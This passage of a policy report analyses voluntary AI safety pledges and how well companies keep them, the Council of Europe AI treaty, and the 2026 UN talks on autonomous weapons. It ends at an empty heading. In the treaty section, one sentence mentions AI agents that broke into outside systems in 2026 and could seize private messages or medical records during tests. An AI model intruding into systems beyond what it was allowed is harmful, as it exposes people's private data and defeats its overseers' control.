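The G7's code of conduct, issued in October 2023 and named after that year's Hiroshima summit, lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. It uses instructions such as "take appropriate measures", "publicly report" and "prioritize", and the developer decides what is appropriate. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed the code in the way they signed some national commitments. In 2025 the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, added a reporting framework in which developers fill in a questionnaire about how they manage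 risk and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare the answers and see which companies sent none, but the OECD does not audit what companies submit.

The newest set is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

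1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

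The signatories wrote only that "we believe each company should implement" these layers. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the text at length, overstates this by saying the document "mandates" them. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has failed to do either. The former official says the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

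This criticism is slightly harsh, since the signatories also wrote near the end that each company is "committed to doing this". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they named no common auditor or single testing method. The auditor's findings also go to the company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

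### Promises an outsider could test

Public documents are enough to check some of these promises. Others require access to the company, or luck.

| Promise | Pledge set | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Seoul | Whether it exists and when it appeared |
| Report a model's capabilities and limits | White House 2023, Seoul, G7 | Whether a report exists, but not what it leaves out |
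| Reward people who report flaws | White House 2023 | Whether the scheme exists and covers AI models |
| Guard model weights | White House 2023, Seoul, G7 | Very little, unless a theft becomes public |
| Stop if risks pass a threshold | Seoul | Whether a threshold exists; the company runs the tests |
| Work with an independent auditor | Accord 2026 | Whether the company names one |
| Give a board committee oversight | Accord 2026 | Whether the company announces one |

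A pledge can go unmet for months even when it is clear whether it has been kept. Around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies had set no deadline, so they could always say that access was coming.

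### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most careful check of whether companies kept their commitments to the White House. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each an excerpt from the original text. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately judged whether documents the company had published before the end of 2024 showed that it had done what each item described. The two agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

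The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies' highest average score, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well they did. Half of them made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Several of them already followed a common industry standard for labelling content.

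Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 percent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Companies also scored poorly on rewards for reporting flaws, at 34 percent. This is odd, because a company that wants people to claim such a reward has good reason to advertise it.

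All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to document red-teaming in every risk area named in the commitments.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Publishing details of how a company guards its weights could also help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but for each weight-security item they found at least one company that had published something relevant, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships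 with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also cannot show what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how easy the promises were for each company to keep. Downs and colleagues saw the same problem in treaty compliance. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a pledge, companies should report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

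### What the safety frameworks contain

The Seoul commitments are better documented because signatories had to publish a frontier safety framework. This sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon needs stronger protection against theft and misuse before release.

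In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All 12 included safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. The more restrictive elements were less common. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of the three.

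All 12 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, to stop developing a model. So only eight of the 20 signatories had put in writing when they would stop. METR's comparison records only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague sentence about stopping counts as much as an exact one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the quality of the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It followed up an earlier assessment by the safety group SaferAI. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. A phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

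| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% |

These scores look very low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, as the researchers point out. It is fairer to compare companies with what their rivals already do. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

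The governance column covers internal oversight, transparency to outsiders and auditing. It gives some idea of how much the 2026 accord could change, because the accord's auditor and board committee fall under it. Judging by their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would have to change more than Anthropic if they treat the accord's "should" as an obligation.

A company with a good safety framework may still fail to follow it. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A company may also take precautions that it never writes down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies pay outsiders to check whether they follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had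 already promised to commission such reviews.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card. The company called the release experimental and said it had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and added more detail later.

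That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time magazine reported. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outsiders who had tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the British institute and other outside testers had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5.

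The Seoul wording does not settle whether Google kept its pledge. Signatories must assess risks before deploying a model and "provide public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, but the text sets no deadline for publishing anything about a particular model and does not define "deploying". If Google finished its tests before the March release and published them in April, it broke no explicit term under any meaning of "deploying". Google's position is slightly weaker under the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised reports on significant new public releases, because an experimental model that anyone can use is hard to describe as anything else. But those commitments set no deadline for the reports either.

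The parliamentarians have the better argument about the purpose of the promise. A safety report is most useful to people who have not yet decided whether to use a model or object to it. If a developer can postpone the report by labelling the release experimental, it can release the model to millions of people before publishing the report. The parliamentarians' first two requests would have been a simple fix, because anyone could then compare two dates.

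### How companies rewrite their own pledges

A company can also change the text of a voluntary commitment it finds inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI released its final framework the month after the model and omitted them. This sequence does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but it does mean that the company never had to act on them.

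Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the more important case, because it was the first framework of this kind and other developers' frameworks resemble it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because the tests and the models both change quickly, but version 3.0, of February 2026, changed the policy's central promise.

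The earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model, whatever its rivals were doing. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company also added public roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also argued that model evaluation was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

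For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. The experts used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade in the section on preventing existential catastrophe was a D+.

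The grades need some caution because they partly reflect whether companies agree with the institute, which gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its factual finding about pause commitments is more useful. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made those pledges depend on what competitors do. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios concluded more broadly in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

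Anthropic's argument has some force. If three rivals have equally capable models, pausing alone would prevent little harm and lose Anthropic customers to them. Announcing a change is also more honest than quietly ignoring a promise. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a commitment to stop is useful only if it still applies when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new condition, the commitment would not apply in any close race, which is when developers have the most reason to neglect safety. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

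Such a change also does not clearly breach the Seoul commitments. The clause that lets approaches evolve covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably dangerous model. On a literal reading, a signatory can loosen even that promise if it publicly explains the change.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute observed that no company had offered to go first, and that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A company cannot meet those conditions by itself, so its support for a pause does not commit it to anything until somebody negotiates an agreement.

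### Did the Seoul pledge spread the frameworks?

Three developers published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind only days before the summit. Google DeepMind may have been preparing for Seoul, but it was not responding to a commitment it had already signed.

Most of the remaining frameworks came out around the deadline. On 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, METR published a list of frameworks that also included those of Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. By December 2025, Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia had published theirs too, bringing the total to nine of the 17 signatories that had no framework before Seoul.

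The other eight did not deliver what they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, apparently because it does not accept IBM's summary or Samsung's framework as fulfilling the pledge. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

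The timing is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. Several large companies that had gone years without a framework published one within a few months of a deadline they had publicly accepted. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the best available comparison, neither signed the commitments nor published frameworks. This also suggests the pledge had an effect, but only weakly, because a company that dislikes such documents would have avoided both.

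Law is the main rival explanation. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, and a European code of practice includes a similar provision. Both date from the second half of 2025, so they cannot directly explain the documents from February of that year, although some companies may have anticipated regulation. They better explain the fuller frameworks of 2026, which the Future of Life Institute links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

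The Seoul pledge therefore probably led several companies to write a framework, or to write one sooner. There is much less evidence that it changed how they build models, and the frameworks' low scores suggest that a company could meet the deadline with a thin document. Missing the deadline had few consequences. The French company Mistral published nothing in time for the Paris summit and still had no full framework in June 2026.

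## The Council of Europe treaty on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the only treaty that deals with AI in general. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Unlike the company pledges, it would give governments legal duties. But it is not in force, and once it is, each government will still have wide discretion over what to ask of AI developers.

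### Who wrote it

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 its Committee of Ministers set up a group to study whether AI needed a treaty. The group argued for a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the group thought detailed duties might be premature, more states would accept a general text, and rigid rules could hold back innovation.

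A second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. It included all 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. China, India and Russia took no part. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined as observers.

Governments kept those observers out of the smaller group that drafted the articles. Officials told the Global Public Policy Institute that a states-only group would work faster and speak more frankly, since leaks had already complicated the talks. The observers could comment on drafts but had little time to do so.

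This secrecy makes it hard to know who conceded what. The committee published four drafts but no national positions, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the secretariat told her they were not public. The drafts show what was removed, but the main evidence of who wanted it removed is the institute's interviews with people involved, some of whom had a position to defend.

### What negotiators gave up

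The treaty's first draft, from June 2022, would have applied to private companies as well as public bodies. It also gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to see the relevant records and to have a human review a decision. A new draft in July 2023 removed the direct rules for companies and most of the individual rights, and the final text did not restore them.

According to the institute, American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public-sector use of AI. The Biden administration had authority over federal agencies, but Congress had passed no general AI law, and the negotiators did not want to act before it did. Britain, Canada and Japan backed them. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. Under the final compromise, every party must address the risks from companies, but it chooses how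 and must declare its choice.

The Commission could give way because the EU was writing its own AI Act, and EU officials knew that complying with the act would satisfy the treaty. Several EU governments, including France and Germany, also preferred a weaker text with many signatories to a stronger one with few. Companies did not need to lobby hard, and their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft, because American firms expected no new rules from the treaty and European firms would face the AI Act anyway. The compromise mattered most for people in countries without such a law, whose governments might otherwise have had to write one.

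American officials argued that the treaty should cover national security, so that a government that used AI for repression could not join and then exempt its security services. EU member states held that national security was outside the EU's powers, and the European Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually accepted an exemption.

The United States signed on the first day, but the institute thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under Donald Trump. The concession on companies therefore secured a signature from the United States, but perhaps nothing more. It may also have kept the support of Britain, Canada and Japan, which could still ratify.

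### The duties

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The wording is firmer for some principles than for others. A party "shall" have measures to protect privacy, but need only promote reliability "as appropriate", and is "called upon" to set up supervised environments for testing.

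The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a welfare office refuses someone a benefit largely on the advice of an AI system, the state must ensure that the office's use of the system is documented, and that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. But the treaty requires remedies only to the extent that the state's existing international obligations already do. A separate article, which has no such limit, requires the state to seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

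Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to repeat this work throughout a system's life. The measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether any uses call for a moratorium or ban, though it does not have to impose one.

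Each party must have at least one independent body that oversees compliance with the treaty and has the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. The parties would also meet in a Conference of the Parties, which could recommend how to interpret the treaty, discuss additions and help to settle disputes. Each party would send the conference a report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could not fine anyone or order a government to change its law. Any party could withdraw on a little over three months' notice.

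The treaty rates fairly high on obligation but low on precision and delegation on the scale of Abbott and colleagues, much like the 1985 ozone convention. It also looks shallow. The explanatory report states that no provision is meant to create new human rights obligations, that "adopt or maintain" allows a party to rely on its existing laws, and that even administrative or non-binding measures may be enough. A country with working data-protection and anti-discrimination laws could probably ratify without changing much, though it might have to give an overseer new powers and would have to report to other governments.

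Stoyanova is less dismissive, arguing that abstract duties need not be weak, because a party's measures must still be consistent with human rights law, and the principles could help that law to develop. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own convention. If it used the AI treaty in a ruling on automated policing, for example, it could make some of the vague principles quite exact. But that would require a suitable case and probably take years.

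### Companies, security, defence and research

A party to the treaty must apply all of it to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner consistent with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary, so a government might try to meet a binding duty by pointing to company pledges.

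A party that did nothing about companies would be in breach of the treaty, so it is slightly too strong to call this an exemption for the private sector, as critics sometimes do. But it would be very hard to show that a party had done too little. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

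The three declarations filed so far show how much room the article leaves:

- The EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act. This covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU.
- Norway will also apply them to companies, but its one-sentence declaration names no law.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" and does not say what they are.

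A company could therefore face fines in one country and a voluntary code in another, even though both governments comply with the same article. The other 18 signatories have not yet made a declaration and can wait until they ratify. A party can also amend its declaration at any time.

The treaty has separate exemptions for national security and national defence. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the treaty without that condition.

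Finally, the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners wanted obligations from the design stage onwards, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation.

### What would reach a frontier developer

The treaty does not mention frontier models, set capability thresholds or name dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Some of its general clauses could still apply to developers of frontier models.

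| Clause | Possible effect on a frontier developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private actors (Article 3) | Its government must address risks from its models | Voluntary measures may be enough |
| Transparency (Article 8) | It may have to disclose information and label AI-generated content | Each government decides what is adequate |
| Testing (Article 16) | It may have to test a model before release and after major changes | Only "where appropriate", with no set tests or pass mark |
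| Moratorium or ban (Article 16) | Its government must consider whether to ban certain uses | No duty to ban anything, and the clause covers uses rather than training |
| Sharing information (Article 25) | Governments may exchange what they know about its risks, including those found in research | No direct duty on the company to tell its government |

The testing clause comes closest to what the Seoul signatories promised. The text allows a party to apply it strictly, by requiring independent tests of every new model and keeping dangerous ones off the market, or loosely, by accepting whatever tests the developer already ran.

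The research clause probably matters more, because some of the worst risks arise before release. A company might train a model, find that it is dangerously good at hacking, and study it for months without offering it to anyone. On a natural reading, the treaty does not cover most of that work. It is less clear whether the treaty applies if the company's own staff use the model every day, since the text does not define "made available for use".

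The exception that brings harmful testing under the treaty may be wider than its drafters expected. If AI agents like those that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 obtain private messages or medical records during a test, the test has plausibly interfered with people's privacy, and the treaty would apply. But it would apply only through a government that had ratified it, and that government could choose its own remedy.

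### One ratification out of five

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories and one ratification as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

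The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, reported the vote under a headline about Europe introducing mandatory rules for state bodies. Even the EU does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties, but headlines like this help explain why many people think it already applies. No further ratification was known by mid-November 2026.

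The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. It signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them appears separately in the register. The three will most likely come from the 15 member states that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain, but any other member state can still sign and ratify.

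The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If four suitable signatories ratified in December 2026, it would bind them and the EU from 1 April 2027.

Some of the delay is routine preparation for ratification. Meta.mk, a Macedonian news site, reported that when North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister praised the treaty's flexibility, but the government still had to carry out an analysis before ratifying. Portfolio suggests a more political reason, which is that entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, where other governments could gradually build expectations about what the treaty requires.

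Signing the treaty without ratifying it may suit many governments. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio describes, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". It has the form of binding law, but for now it mostly lets governments show that they support AI rules based on human rights. They get credit for signing and avoid the scrutiny that ratification would bring.

### Has anyone changed course because of it?

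No government is known to have passed a law because of the treaty, and no developer is known to have changed a test or delayed a release. This is unsurprising because the treaty is not in force, but the one ratification suggests that entry into force might not change much. The EU adopted its AI Act before the treaty opened for signature. The decision authorising the EU's signature, which Stoyanova quotes, provides for the treaty to take effect in the Union "exclusively" through the act and other relevant EU law. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated by saying that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. Because the treaty followed European law, it did not create the duties that European companies now have.

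The negotiations also produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Its use is voluntary and open to governments whether or not they have signed the treaty. It may well help a small ministry that has never assessed an AI system. About 100 participants from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025, according to the Global Public Policy Institute, but attendance is weak evidence that anyone later changed how they bought or used AI.

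The Council of Europe has also approached companies directly, signing a cooperation agreement with Microsoft in October 2026 (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the treaty, which only states and the EU can join.

The treaty's first real effects are more likely in countries that have no AI law. North Macedonia plans to bring its legislation into line with the treaty before ratifying. If the treaty leads it to create an independent overseer, the change will probably affect welfare offices and police forces more than frontier laboratories.

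### The case for starting with a framework

Defenders of the treaty can reply that it is too early to judge, because governments can add stricter duties to a framework convention later, as they did for ozone. An early draft, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, referred to "further binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors. The final treaty's preamble still provides for further instruments on "specific issues", a phrase broad enough to cover a protocol on testing frontier models. Singapore's proposed UN convention relies on the same idea.

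This makes some sense. Rules written in 2022 around the models of that year might already be useless. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention has lasted for more than two decades partly, in the institute's view, because it is not tied to particular technologies. The first parties would also have unusual influence, because they would adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force. A small group of committed governments could ask for detailed reports and hold public hearings, though strict reporting might discourage others from joining later.

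The treaty allows its parties to add stronger obligations later but does not require them to. It sets no timetable for a protocol and lists no subjects for one. Amending the treaty would be slow because every party would have to accept the change, so one reluctant government could block a stronger duty for companies. A separate protocol could avoid that veto by binding only the states that ratified it. However, those would probably be the states most in favour of stronger rules, and several of the likeliest already apply the EU's rules or follow them closely.

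A protocol on frontier AI would need to include the countries where frontier developers are based. The United States has signed the treaty but is unlikely to ratify it soon. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every existing party.

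## The campaign and talks for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The discussions concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Some of these weapons use no AI, and the talks do not cover the safety of frontier models. Even so, the talks are the longest-running example in AI of a public campaign working with a formal treaty process.

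### How the talks began

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Stop Killer Robots coalition in 2013, and it now has more than 300 member organisations. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. It does not object to remotely piloted drones whose operators choose the targets.

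The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. States add rules to it through protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus.

In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which created no new duties. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

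The parties review the convention every five years. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others prevented a mandate to negotiate, and the experts simply carried on. Their instructions have changed slowly since then:

| Year | What the parties told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature |
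| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, with its legal nature still open |

The 2021 wording, reproduced in United Nations (2022), already contained the verb "elaborate", which the parties settled on in 2026 instead of "negotiate". Over five years of talks, they replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument" and added a deadline.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by vote, so supporters of a treaty have used it to show their numbers. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). The resolution led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. Later that year, 156 states supported a resolution asking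 the CCW parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with 9 abstentions, including China's. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Support had held roughly steady as the requests became more demanding, but the United States and Israel had not voted against the 2024 resolution.

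These resolutions are not binding, and a government gives up very little by voting for one. A better measure of support is how many states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, that number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, slightly more than half of all CCW parties.

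### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its elements by consensus, including a description of the weapons, which it had failed to agree on for years. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. At the final session the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the description depends on what a system can do, not what its designers meant it for, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid it by calling a weapon defensive. By his account, the description would cover a system that searches an area for any tank and chooses among those it finds, but it seems not to cover a system told to attack one particular formation that its operators have identified.

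The elements also call for enough human judgment and control to comply with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. But getting every state to accept them required concessions. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement for a person to check targets preselected by AI before a strike. The draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an organisation that promotes the law of war, had requested.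 ICRC (2026) also wanted to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

Turkey accepted the elements only after putting on record that the word "must" in them described duties states already had. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

### Five days in Geneva

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026, and its main task was to decide what to do with the elements. The delegations wanted very different things:

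| State | Preferred next step |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding treaty within one year |
| France | Combine binding and non-binding rules |
| United States | Develop a non-binding instrument over five years |
| Israel | No binding instrument |
| Russia | Continue discussions in the expert group, with no new restrictions |

The seven-state proposal closely matched the campaign's request. Four days before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American timetable, pointing out that states can agree treaties in 15 months.

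Russia prevented the conference from starting properly by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The agenda could not be adopted without Russia's consent, so the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the discussion into closed informal meetings, where it stayed for much of the week. These meetings excluded the campaigners, who had spent years supplying arguments and draft wording to friendly delegations.

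On Thursday Russia demanded changes to passages of the report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. By Friday night the talks had overrun. A draft then in circulation would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly have codified existing law, with room for new rules where appropriate, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. One diplomat said that only one delegation still actively opposed negotiating, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent", suggesting that others shared the blame.

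The parties reached the deal shortly before five on Saturday morning. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, but Thöni confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word. The expert group now has two years to write a text and recommend its legal status. The parties will then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture, as Thöni explained in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

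Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. A News reported that the ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says that the parties agreed to open formal negotiations, but Russia had refused to put that in writing.

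### How the consensus rule weakened the mandate

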